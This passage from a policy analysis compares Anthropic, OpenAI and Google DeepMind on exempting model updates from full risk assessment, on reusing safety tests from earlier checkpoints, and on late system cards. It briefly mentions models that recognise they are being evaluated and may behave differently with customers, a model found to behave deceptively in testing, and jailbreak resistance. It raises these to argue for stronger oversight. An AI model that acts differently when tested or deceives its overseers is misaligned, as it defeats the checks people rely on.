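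Neither numerical triggers nor expert judgment works better in all of the earlier examples. With the four 1.5x updates, the baseline matters more than the choice between them. A 4x trigger requires an assessment at the fourth update if the developer measures from the last full test, but never does if it measures from the previous release. An expert told to compare each model only with the previous one would have the same problem. With a fixed baseline, the expert might do better than the 4x trigger by ordering an assessment at 3.4x because the model was already close to a dangerous level.

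In the GPT-5 series, a cut-off of 2.9 points above GPT-5.2 would single out GPT-5.5, which seems sensible. But with a cut-off of 2.4, the result for GPT-5.4 would depend on a rounding error in its score. Staff also couldn't tell from any index score that they should check the cyber skills of a model built for coding, such as GPT-5.3 Codex, so judgment works better there. Judgment is less reliable on the 50 hacking tasks, where an expert who wants to release the model can reasonably dismiss a 10-point rise as noise, and then dismiss the next one too. A rule that required a larger test after any rise of that size would remove the temptation. In the ten-step attack, a fixed trigger works only if it applies to complete attacks, and choosing that measure takes judgment.

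The better design is to require a full assessment whenever a model's gain over the last fully tested model exceeds a fixed threshold. Experts could order one below that threshold for any reason, but could not waive one above it. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy worked much like this. Its weakness was measuring gains by effective compute, which Anthropic could have replaced with better tests while keeping the fixed baseline and threshold.

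A 4x trigger would add work, but a manageable amount. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's example, it would require a full assessment roughly every four months. That is close to the three-month schedule that Anthropic abandoned, but it is also within the interval at which Anthropic has already promised to publish Risk Reports, so much of the work would be due anyway.

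## Who makes the decision and who can overrule it

Senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind review at least some finished risk assessments. The companies' frameworks are much less clear about who reviews an exemption, meaning a decision that an update doesn't need a new assessment. Most of the review procedures begin when staff hand over a document, such as a Risk Report or a set of test results. An exemption doesn't require such a document, so the staff who made it may be the only people who see it.

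The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's (April 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants an exemption | Not named; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Not named; the Safety Advisory Group if the case is unclear | Not named |
| Who accepts a finished assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice | An unnamed "governance function", if the model has reached a threshold |
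| Who can overrule them | Not stated, but some reports need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board | Not stated |
| Promised record of an exemption | None | Only if the group made the decision | None |

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic bases its off-cycle rule on what "we determine", without saying who makes that determination. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the most likely person, because the officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. The officer also approves "relevant" deployment decisions based on Anthropic's risk assessments. But an exempt update may have no new risk assessment, and it isn't clear whether its release would count as "relevant". Version 2 of the policy was clearer because it expressly let the officer order a full assessment of a model that hadn't met the trigger.

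The officer also oversees whether the policy gets enough resources. One person with all these duties can decide quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. The drawback is that an officer who asks for another assessment may also have to find the people to do it.

Many more people are involved in a Risk Report. Internal experts draft it, colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. Anthropic must share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which gives them a chance to spot mistakes.

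Anthropic doesn't extend this procedure to system cards or off-cycle analyses. Since May 2026, a system card has been able to raise the baseline for later models, so a document that the chief executive never had to approve can make the next update look minor. Anthropic may well have an approval process for system cards, but the policy doesn't require one. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies, captured a newer version of the policy on 21 October, so some of these details may have changed since July.

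### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer usually approve a Risk Report before the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about it. The Trust is a body separate from the board that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust receive the report with the internal feedback, so they can see what objections staff raised.

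The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only if the decision to go ahead relies in major part on a marginal risk argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger given the risks that other developers' models already pose. An exemption often rests on a similar argument, that an update adds little to what Anthropic's own earlier models could do. The argument about competitors is more worrying, because Anthropic makes it only when it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and because Anthropic has at least assessed its own earlier models. Still, the difference in oversight is large, since the first argument requires the board's approval and Anthropic doesn't have to tell the board about the second.

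The Trust has other ways to find out. Anthropic must brief it regularly on training, capability evaluations and safeguards. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers. The Trust could use this power in response to Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold for automated research, even if the policy doesn't require a review. The power is less useful for a minor update, because the Trust can't request a review of an exemption and might have to wait months for a Risk Report that covers the update.

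Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, criticised the policy before the Trust gained these powers. One of their concerns remains fair, because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that Anthropic require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, which they think would be a relatively small burden.

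This rule would handle exemptions well because it depends on how capable a model is, not on how much it has changed. But at the 2026 pace of launches, a board that had to approve most new models might stop reviewing them closely. The board could instead approve a line of models once, with a limit on how far later versions may improve before Anthropic has to seek approval again.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

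OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The group assesses a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Leadership then decides whether to release the model, and it can accept risks the group advised against.

OpenAI also says that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". This is reasonable, since a committee could otherwise block a release by never finishing its review. The rule also makes clear that the chief executive is responsible for the result. But the group's members depend on the people they advise for reappointment, which might discourage them from objecting too often.

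The group has more power over which updates the framework covers than over whether they are released. Its ruling in unclear cases is final, and a covered update must go through the tests before release. The rules allow the chief executive to release a covered update against the group's advice, but not without the tests.

The group's strongest power may therefore be its ruling on coverage, although staff normally have to refer the case first. The group is also responsible for overseeing adherence to the framework, which should allow it to look at cases that nobody referred. It could, for example, check a sample of recent exemptions every few months, but OpenAI doesn't commit it to doing so.

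At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and require reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. Anthropic's policy doesn't spell out a comparable power, although a company's board normally has authority over its chief executive. OpenAI promises its committee "visibility into processes", which may not include notice of every decision, so the committee may be unable to question some exemptions because it hasn't heard about them.

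OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports to the group and the group's decisions and reasoning, so any exemption the group granted should have a written record. It does not promise to document exemptions that staff thought were obvious, or leadership's reasons for rejecting the group's advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, but an exempt update may have neither.

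Records kept under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could also help. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In the new document, OpenAI commits to recording why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this justification.

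Staff could check each update against those conditions. That would be a much better test than asking whether a gain was "unexpectedly" large, because it starts from OpenAI's reasons for thinking the earlier model was safe enough. It isn't clear whether OpenAI writes a new justification for each update or relies on the old one.

### Google DeepMind's governance function

Google DeepMind doesn't name a committee or officer anywhere in its framework. Its governance section describes a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with clearly allocated responsibilities, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. Under the framework, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework. Outsiders can't tell who sits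 on these bodies, how senior they are, or who could overrule them.

Google DeepMind could describe the committee's role without naming the committee, for example by saying whether the reviewers report to the executive in charge of the launch. A company has some reason not to publish committee names, since they can change with every reorganisation.

The governance function also has less to review than its counterparts at the other two companies. If a full assessment finds a model below every Tracked Capability Level and Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable, and the framework doesn't call for a separate decision by the governance function. This was the case for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, although it had reached two alert thresholds. An update that skips the full assessment because its baseline was below every level doesn't need the governance function's approval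 either. Both kinds of decision may reach the same reviewers, but only because neither goes to the governance function.

Oddly, Google DeepMind's governance function must find the risk acceptable before the company gives a new model to a few trusted testers ahead of a full assessment, but not before it releases an exempt update to the public. There is some logic to this, since the update's predecessor had a full assessment and the testers' model has not. However, the public release reaches far more people, so wrongly exempting an update would do more damage.

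Google DeepMind keeps the best public record of exemptions. In its model cards for the exempt Gemini Flash models, the company identifies the earlier assessment it relied on and explains why it thought no new one was necessary, so outsiders can check the reasoning against the benchmark scores. Its framework doesn't require the cards to include this information.

The company also reviews its adherence to the framework at least once a year, using its adherence records and other sources, and sends the result to the corporate governance bodies. This review could uncover a bad exemption, although perhaps only after several more updates had relied on it.

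### How staff can challenge an exemption

An engineer at Anthropic who thinks the Responsible Scaling Officer was wrong to treat a significantly more capable new model as minor can report this anonymously or under her own name. She can send the report to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If her complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect her from retaliation.

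Anthropic also updates the board every quarter on reports of potential noncompliance, including those it couldn't substantiate. If it substantiates a report involving a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. A noncompliance report may therefore be the only sure way to bring an exemption to the board's attention.

The engineer would have trouble proving that anyone broke a rule. The policy relies on Anthropic's judgment of what counts as "significantly more capable", and the officer is the person who makes judgment calls about the policy, so the officer could judge badly and still comply with it.

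The engineer might do better with a less formal approach. In a revised reporting policy, released internally in February 2026 and published in March, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally about potential violations. In a summary that may predate this revision, AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, noted that the reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and that other policies cover other misconduct. AIWI also thought that research partners and outside evaluators could use the reporting channel, which would help because an evaluator who tested an earlier version may be best placed to notice that a new one is much stronger.

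Anthropic also says it won't impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. A former employee who disagreed with an exemption could therefore say so, though confidentiality duties might limit how much evidence they could share.

An engineer at OpenAI has an easier first step, which is to argue that the case is ambiguous. Serious disagreement among staff is good evidence that it is. The Safety Advisory Group then has to decide, and OpenAI has to document the decision. If her colleagues refuse to refer the case, she can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which covers concerns about how OpenAI implements the framework as well as possible violations, so she doesn't have to prove a breach. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of noncompliance, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to passing those reports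 to the board.

Google DeepMind mentions escalation procedures in its framework but doesn't describe a channel for reporting noncompliance, though Google may well have one elsewhere. An employee who wanted to challenge an exemption would need to know the internal rules, and outsiders can't judge how well those rules would protect her.

Companies can also find these problems themselves, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it disclosed that evaluators had replaced some test tasks without amending the policy. The first version of the policy had the board approve evaluations in advance, so the change may have bypassed the board. Anthropic said the new tests were better, and they may well have been, but an approval step is supposed to let someone else check that before the change.

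### Anthropic's outside review of procedure

Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check that each Risk Report appeared on time, that the chief executive and the officer approved it, and that the board received its quarterly updates on noncompliance reports.

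A reviewer would not normally decide whether a model was significantly more capable than the ones before it, because that is a question of substance. The reviewer could still ask whether anyone compared the models before release, and who did so. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to write down the comparison, so there may be no evidence of whether it happened. At the 2026 pace, each annual review would also have to cover about 14 launches.

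A short log, perhaps a page per launch, would make exemptions much easier to review. For each update, the company would record the baseline model, the evidence considered, the reason for the exemption and the name of the person who decided. Anthropic's outside reviewer could then check that every launch had an entry, and the board could read the entries each quarter alongside the noncompliance reports. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could use a similar log to find cases that staff should have referred to it. Google DeepMind already publishes most of this on its model cards and would mainly have to add who made the decision.

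## Using safety tests run on an earlier checkpoint

Some of the safety results behind a model's release may come from a checkpoint saved weeks earlier, because expert testing is slow and post-training continues in the meantime. If the developer keeps those results, it is treating the later training as a minor update, though its staff may not realize they have made that decision. The frameworks' rules for updates don't clearly cover this case, because they mostly compare one release with another, and the earlier and final checkpoints belong to the same release.

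### Why the tested model differs from the released one

Suppose outside specialists need four weeks to find out how much a model helps with biological weapons. If they have to test the final weights, the finished model sits unused that whole time, which is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's launches in 2026. Giving the specialists a checkpoint four weeks before post-training ends would avoid this delay.

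Fixing a problem found in testing also makes the test results out of date. If specialists find that the model reveals too much about a toxin, the developer retrains it, and their results then apply to a version that nobody will use. The developer has to test again after every fix or accept some mismatch between the tested and released versions.

Some of the mismatch is deliberate, as with the variant that OpenAI tests because it rarely refuses. But such a variant, if built from an early checkpoint, also misses the last weeks of training, which may have added capabilities.

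The frameworks don't specify which checkpoint to test. OpenAI designs its tests to approximate what an attacker could get out of the "deployment candidate model", and requires its automated tests on every covered model before deployment. This suggests the automated tests should run on a model very close to the release, but OpenAI doesn't say what happens if the candidate changes afterwards. Google DeepMind applies its risk process to "various checkpoints or versions" and doesn't specify which one gets the full assessment before a first release. Its material capability change assessment, which compares a checkpoint with the last fully tested one, would be a good check on the final weeks of training, but the company describes it as a check on "subsequent" versions, so it may not apply before a model's first launch. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which tests an update needs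 or which checkpoint to run them on.

Testing early can be reasonable. Evaluators who have a month with a nearly finished model can fix their tools and try several lines of attack, and they may learn more than they would in a rushed week with the final one. If they find the model far below every threshold, a little more training is unlikely to close the gap. But a model that seems nearly finished because it has had 90% of its total training compute may still lack much of the post-training that teaches it to reason and use tools.

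### The o1 system card

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released the full version of o1, a reasoning model it had previewed in September. The system card rated it Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, pointed out that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks.

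An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. According to Roon, the dangerous-capability tests used an earlier checkpoint that didn't follow instructions as well, and the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". He didn't know why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already drafted a review of the card, concluding that the tests must be badly flawed because he didn't believe that o1 was no better than o1-preview at so many tasks. After learning about the earlier checkpoint, he argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the results were obsolete. The card also left him unsure whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful version. He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and asked which results applied to the released models, but had received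 no substantive reply when he published two days later.

Roon gave two reasons for using the older results: progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more system cards, and the tests were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, not to show off their abilities. The first reason is understandable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't add a sentence identifying the checkpoint.

The second reason is a poor defence. A company that tests a weaker version for marketing undersells its product and harms nobody else, but one that does so to certify safety understates the risk. OpenAI had also warned in the card, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that its tests were only a lower bound on potential risks. A lower bound measured on a weaker model is even less informative about how dangerous the released one could be.

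The tested checkpoint may have been worse than the released o1 in other ways. It did substantially worse than its predecessors on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Later training may have fixed this, but readers of the card couldn't tell. An outdated result can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

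The practical danger was probably small. Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a Medium rating in more areas, but said he would have been surprised if it had reached High. He worried more that the same combination of mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to release a High model with a Medium rating. OpenAI could also have run another round of tests on the final version before launch without mentioning it, though Roon's explanation makes this less likely.

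### Shorter tests and "near final" models

OpenAI was much clearer about its next reasoning model, o3-mini, which it released in January 2025. The *o3-mini system card* distinguishes a "near final" checkpoint from the launched one and says they differ by "small incremental post training improvements" on the same base model. OpenAI reused the near-final checkpoint's results from red teaming, in which people try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and from two studies of whether the model could persuade people. It ran every other evaluation on the final model.

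This division of work is sensible because it carries over the tests that take people a long time and repeats the ones that don't. Readers can also see which results to treat with caution. The statement would be stronger if it gave the comparison behind OpenAI's conclusion that the older findings "remain valid", because without it readers have to take the company's word that the improvements were small.

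Three months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests, from months to days according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called this "reckless".

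According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI responded that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on "near final" models. A few days may be enough to run automated tests on the final version if people have already spent weeks testing an earlier one. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair, since OpenAI had far less experience of such testing in 2023.

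But the answer works only if the expert tests on the earlier version are thorough and the "near final" version is close enough to the final one. City AM also reported that some researchers at the company thought it was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as bioweapons. In the o1 case, the gap between versions was large enough for an employee to tell people to "mostly ignore evaluations" and try the model instead. Four days after the report, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which says that OpenAI's public disclosures will include the scope of testing for major deployments but doesn't commit it to naming the checkpoints.

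### Outside evaluators and early versions

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for early access, so their findings describe whatever version the developer gave them. They may not know how that version differs from the one released to the public.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes tests that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran together before o1's release. METR also tested o1, on tasks that a model has to carry out by itself. With tools METR had tailored to it, o1 did about as well as people with a two-hour limit. That was far more impressive than the results of OpenAI's own autonomy tests, so Mowshowitz inferred that METR had probably tested the final o1. He couldn't confirm this from the o1 system card, and he didn't know which version the two institutes had received.

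Outside evaluators can easily underestimate a model. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model used the tools incorrectly. METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had trained the model to use. If OpenAI had then trained the model further on those formats, METR's result would have quickly become outdated, even if the model had learned nothing new about the tasks.

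The released version can also be weaker than the one outsiders tested. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, examined a prerelease version of o3 in late 2024. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, the foundation said the public version was "a different model" tuned for chat and product use, and that all its compute tiers were smaller than the version it had tested, according to BusinessGhana. Epoch AI scored the public o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI had claimed over 25% in December. Epoch said other possible explanations for the gap included better tools at OpenAI, more computing per problem, and a different selection of problems.

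For severe risks, testing a checkpoint stronger than the released model is the safer kind of mismatch, because the results overstate what the public can do with the model. It still causes a problem if the developer later uses that checkpoint as the baseline for judging updates. An update could have been much more capable than the public o3 and still have looked no better than the prerelease version.

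In *GPT-5.5 released*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter describes a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as applying to "the evaluated checkpoint". This wording is more accurate than attributing the finding to GPT-5.5 in general, but readers also need to know whether that checkpoint is the one being sold.

### Which versions the 2026 documents describe

By 2026 the difficulty extended beyond pre-launch checkpoints. Several versions on sale at once can share a model name, and a developer may use tests of one named model to draw conclusions about another. The table shows one release from each company.

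| Release in 2026 | Version or earlier model that the developer identifies | Conclusion on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August update (OpenAI) | The August versions, as distinct from the July versions still in use | High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry; below High for AI self-improvement |
| Claude Opus 5, July (Anthropic) | Its own pre-deployment tests, with Fable 5 as the comparison | Not more capable overall than Fable 5; no new concerning alignment properties |
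| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September (Google DeepMind) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, the last fully tested version | Unlikely to reach any Tracked or Critical Capability Level |

OpenAI released new versions of two models under their old names, while the July versions stayed in use in Codex and Work, two other OpenAI products. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* labels each version by month so readers can tell which one a result belongs to. OpenAI also kept the existing GPT-5.6 safeguards for the August versions, so it didn't have to prove that the update was small.

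Tests of the same version can still use different settings. OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, on the August models at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use them that way. Its September launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reported the highest benchmark score at any effort level (Fortune, 2026). Each choice makes sense by itself, since routine safety tests should reflect ordinary use and a benchmark can fairly show a model's best. But anyone who reads the two kinds of score together will picture a product as capable as the maximum setting and as well behaved as the minimum one, a combination OpenAI may not have tested.

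Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relies partly on an earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5. That is good evidence that Opus 5 poses no greater weapons risk, unless it is better at a particular dangerous skill. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour, because a less capable model can be less honest. Anthropic therefore needed its separate finding that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties.

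Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more direct evidence on cyber risk. Anthropic ran an internal suite of cyber evaluations on the two models and reported that they matched or exceeded Mythos 5, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the tests in the card. A developer that can repeat a suite like this for every release can probably also run it on the last checkpoint before launch.

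### How to show that two checkpoints are equivalent

A developer that wants to rely on earlier results should have to show that the later training made no important difference. Suppose specialists have spent four weeks testing checkpoint A on biology. On a short automated biology quiz, A scored 40%. The developer now wants to release checkpoint B, which has had three more weeks of post-training. It could proceed as follows:

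1. Before the extra training starts, staff decide how far the quiz score can rise before the specialists' findings expire. They choose 5 points.
2. They list the training that B receives after A, including its purpose, the data and the amount.
3. They run the quiz and the other automated tests on B, with the same tools and settings as before.
4. If B scores 43%, the specialists' findings stand. If it scores 48%, the specialists come back before the release.

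Staff can use the quiz to check with little effort whether the specialists' work is out of date, but it can't replace the specialists. They can use the list in step 2 to decide what else to rerun. For example, if B has had a lot of training on computer security, they should repeat the hacking tests even if the quiz score hasn't changed.

Each part of this procedure can fail.

#### Misleading lists of training

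A list of changes describes what the developer tried to do, which may not match what happened. OpenAI could fairly have described its June 2025 update to o4-mini as "small incremental" improvements before having to withdraw it.

Training a model to follow instructions better can raise its usable ability in every domain at once, though it would look harmless on a list of training changes next to chemistry or hacking. A model that ignores half of a task's instructions will fail the task however much it knows. According to Roon, poor instruction-following was part of the reason for o1's low scores on the dangerous-capability tests.

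#### Badly chosen tolerances

How large a score increase the developer should tolerate depends on how close the model is to a threshold. A 5-point rise may be fine if the specialists found the earlier checkpoint nearly useless, but not if they found it just short of dangerous. Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose baseline had already reached two alert thresholds, needed a much tighter tolerance than a model far below them. The tolerance also can't be smaller than the quiz's margin of error, so the developer may need a longer quiz to reduce that margin.

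Staff should also set the tolerance before they see B's score. Google DeepMind's explanation for Gemini 3.8 Flash's lower content-safety score may well be right, but it would be more convincing if the company had said in advance how large a drop would lead to more tests.

The baseline also needs to be fixed in advance. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz criticised Google's safety report on that model for comparing it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always came out ahead. In the example, a developer could do the same by comparing B with whichever saved checkpoint gave the smallest rise.

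#### Reruns that miss the change

Tests that take little effort are the most likely to be run when time is short. *Reminder*, a LessWrong post about the o1 dispute, argues that researchers will cut corners on any test they dislike running, and that safety researchers should therefore design tests that take almost no effort to run. This is good advice for choosing what to rerun, but a set of tests chosen for convenience may miss skills that only a human tester can draw out.

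In the example, B might know no more biology than A but follow instructions much better. Its quiz score would stay at 40%, but a specialist might get far more help from it. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.7 Flash fell short of the CCL partly because specialists had to steer it. A later version that needed less steering could undermine that judgment without scoring higher on a quiz. The developer could reduce this risk by having one or two specialists repeat a single scenario with B, which would take days rather than weeks.

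Rerunning old attacks is also a weak test of a new version. Before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, its testers wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions of the model and then ran the same prompts on the later one. If a developer has trained the model to resist those prompts, it will do well on the rerun but may still be jailbroken by new ones. Testers need at least a short session to adapt their attacks to the version that will ship.

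Both checkpoints also have to be tested under the same conditions. Fortune describes "benchmaxxing" as rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. A developer comparing checkpoints is tempted to do the opposite and stop testing B as soon as its results look like A's. If A's score was the best of several attempts at the highest effort, B's score should be too.

Some models may also recognise that they are in a test. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon was much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, though he found it unclear how much this affected the results. If B is better than A at spotting tests, the two could behave identically in every rerun but differently with customers. Further reruns wouldn't reveal this, so the developer would have to monitor internal use of B before releasing it.

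The rerun should cover behaviour as well as ability. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour only because it tested the new version for deception. OpenAI has since said that it tests, both during training and before deployment, whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Comparing the two sets of results would let it check whether the later training had made a model harder to monitor.

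A developer could publish the whole comparison in a few lines, giving the two checkpoints, the training between them, the tolerance and the scores. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) would be a convenient place for it.

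## Publishing the safety document on time

If a developer publishes a system card weeks after the model, customers have to decide whether to switch without seeing how the new checkpoint compares with the old one, and outside experts can't question the developer's reasoning until many people already rely on the model. Such delays matter more now because, at Anthropic's 2026 pace, a card published three weeks after its model would come out only days before the next launch.

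In early 2025 OpenAI and Google each published a safety document about three weeks after an important release, and OpenAI decided not to write one for GPT-4.1. Google has since published more promptly, though many of its newer model cards are short and refer readers to older ones.

### What the companies promised

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe three voluntary promises that Google made alongside other AI companies:

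- At the White House in July 2023, the companies pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports should cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them.
- After a G7 meeting in October 2023, they committed to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of their advanced systems.
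- At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they promised public transparency about their safety evaluations, unless publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The three developers have also made promises of their own:

- OpenAI said on 15 April 2025 that it would continue to publish its Preparedness findings "with each frontier model release".
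- Google DeepMind said in April 2025 that it would publish reports on its dangerous-capability tests "at regular cadences", and a detailed technical report once per model family.
- Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days for some internal models.

Google DeepMind promises less in its current framework than it did in 2025. Under version 3.1, the company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework gives no date for public reports.

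The joint promises don't set a publication deadline in days either, unlike some of the newer laws, so a company can publish weeks late and still argue that it kept its word. The White House pledge covers only models that advance the state of the art, which leaves out most minor updates.

In OpenAI's promise, "with each frontier model release" can mean more than three weeks later, although the phrase suggests the same day and makes the promise look stricter. The same sentence lists past releases for which OpenAI had already done this, including deep research, whose system card came out 23 days after the product.

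### Deep research

Deep research is an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI released it on 2 February 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*, and published its system card on 25 February. Between those dates, ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use it in the countries where OpenAI had launched it.

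OpenAI seems to have treated the Pro launch as a limited release that didn't yet need a card. A petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, claimed that the company had committed to publishing one only when it widened access to Plus subscribers. A petition is a weak source, but Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that the Plus rollout began on the day the card appeared. OpenAI says in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it carried out rigorous safety testing and its Preparedness evaluations before the Pro launch.

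Critics objected that the public had no way to know this in February. In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz called the release "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. He argued that OpenAI should have used deep research in its Preparedness tests of o3-mini, which it had released two days earlier. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was excited to try the product but sad that OpenAI had published neither a system card nor a brief discussion of its red teaming.

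In the card, OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four of its risk categories. Its rules at the time allowed the release of models rated Medium or below. Two months earlier, it had rated o1 Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Pro subscribers therefore used deep research for 23 days before OpenAI published the card showing that it considered the product riskier than o1 in those two categories.

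OpenAI presented deep research as a new "agentic capability", but it also gave the public its first access to an early version of o3, a model OpenAI didn't release under its own name until April. A company that thinks of a release as a new feature may overlook that it also includes a new model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Google had claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the release was not a minor update. Nolan and Kahn judged that the White House pledge almost certainly covered it.

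On 2 April, Google DeepMind told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". It published the card two weeks later. A Google spokesperson later called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported.

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement didn't mention safety once. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. If Google did test the model first, as it says, a closer comparison would be a carmaker that did its crash tests on time but didn't publish the results.

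Criticism continued after the card came out. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called its six pages "meager". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said it gave too little information, too late, to verify Google's public commitments, according to Dataconomy (2025). Thomas Woodside, another critic, noted that Google had last reported on dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had also released no report on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same month, though a spokesperson said one was "coming soon".

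Google then added to the card in stages. On 28 April it mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), last updated on 9 May, covers both the March version and a new one from 6 May. The March version was the latest for 42 days and had no card for the first 22. The fuller technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out in late June, when the March version was already out of date.

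#### The British parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI organised. TIME described them as a cross-party group that included Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. Three more have signed since.

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) says the card appeared "a month later", which overstates the delay by about a week. Its stronger objection is that calling a model "experimental" doesn't release Google from its safety obligations, because a model that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

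In a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson replied that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson also said that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers check the company's models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The information about testing was new, because in April the company hadn't answered when reporters asked whether government institutes had tested the model. But the spokesperson didn't say when the institute ran its tests or on which version.

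The signatories had made three demands, and Google DeepMind has since met one of them fairly well:
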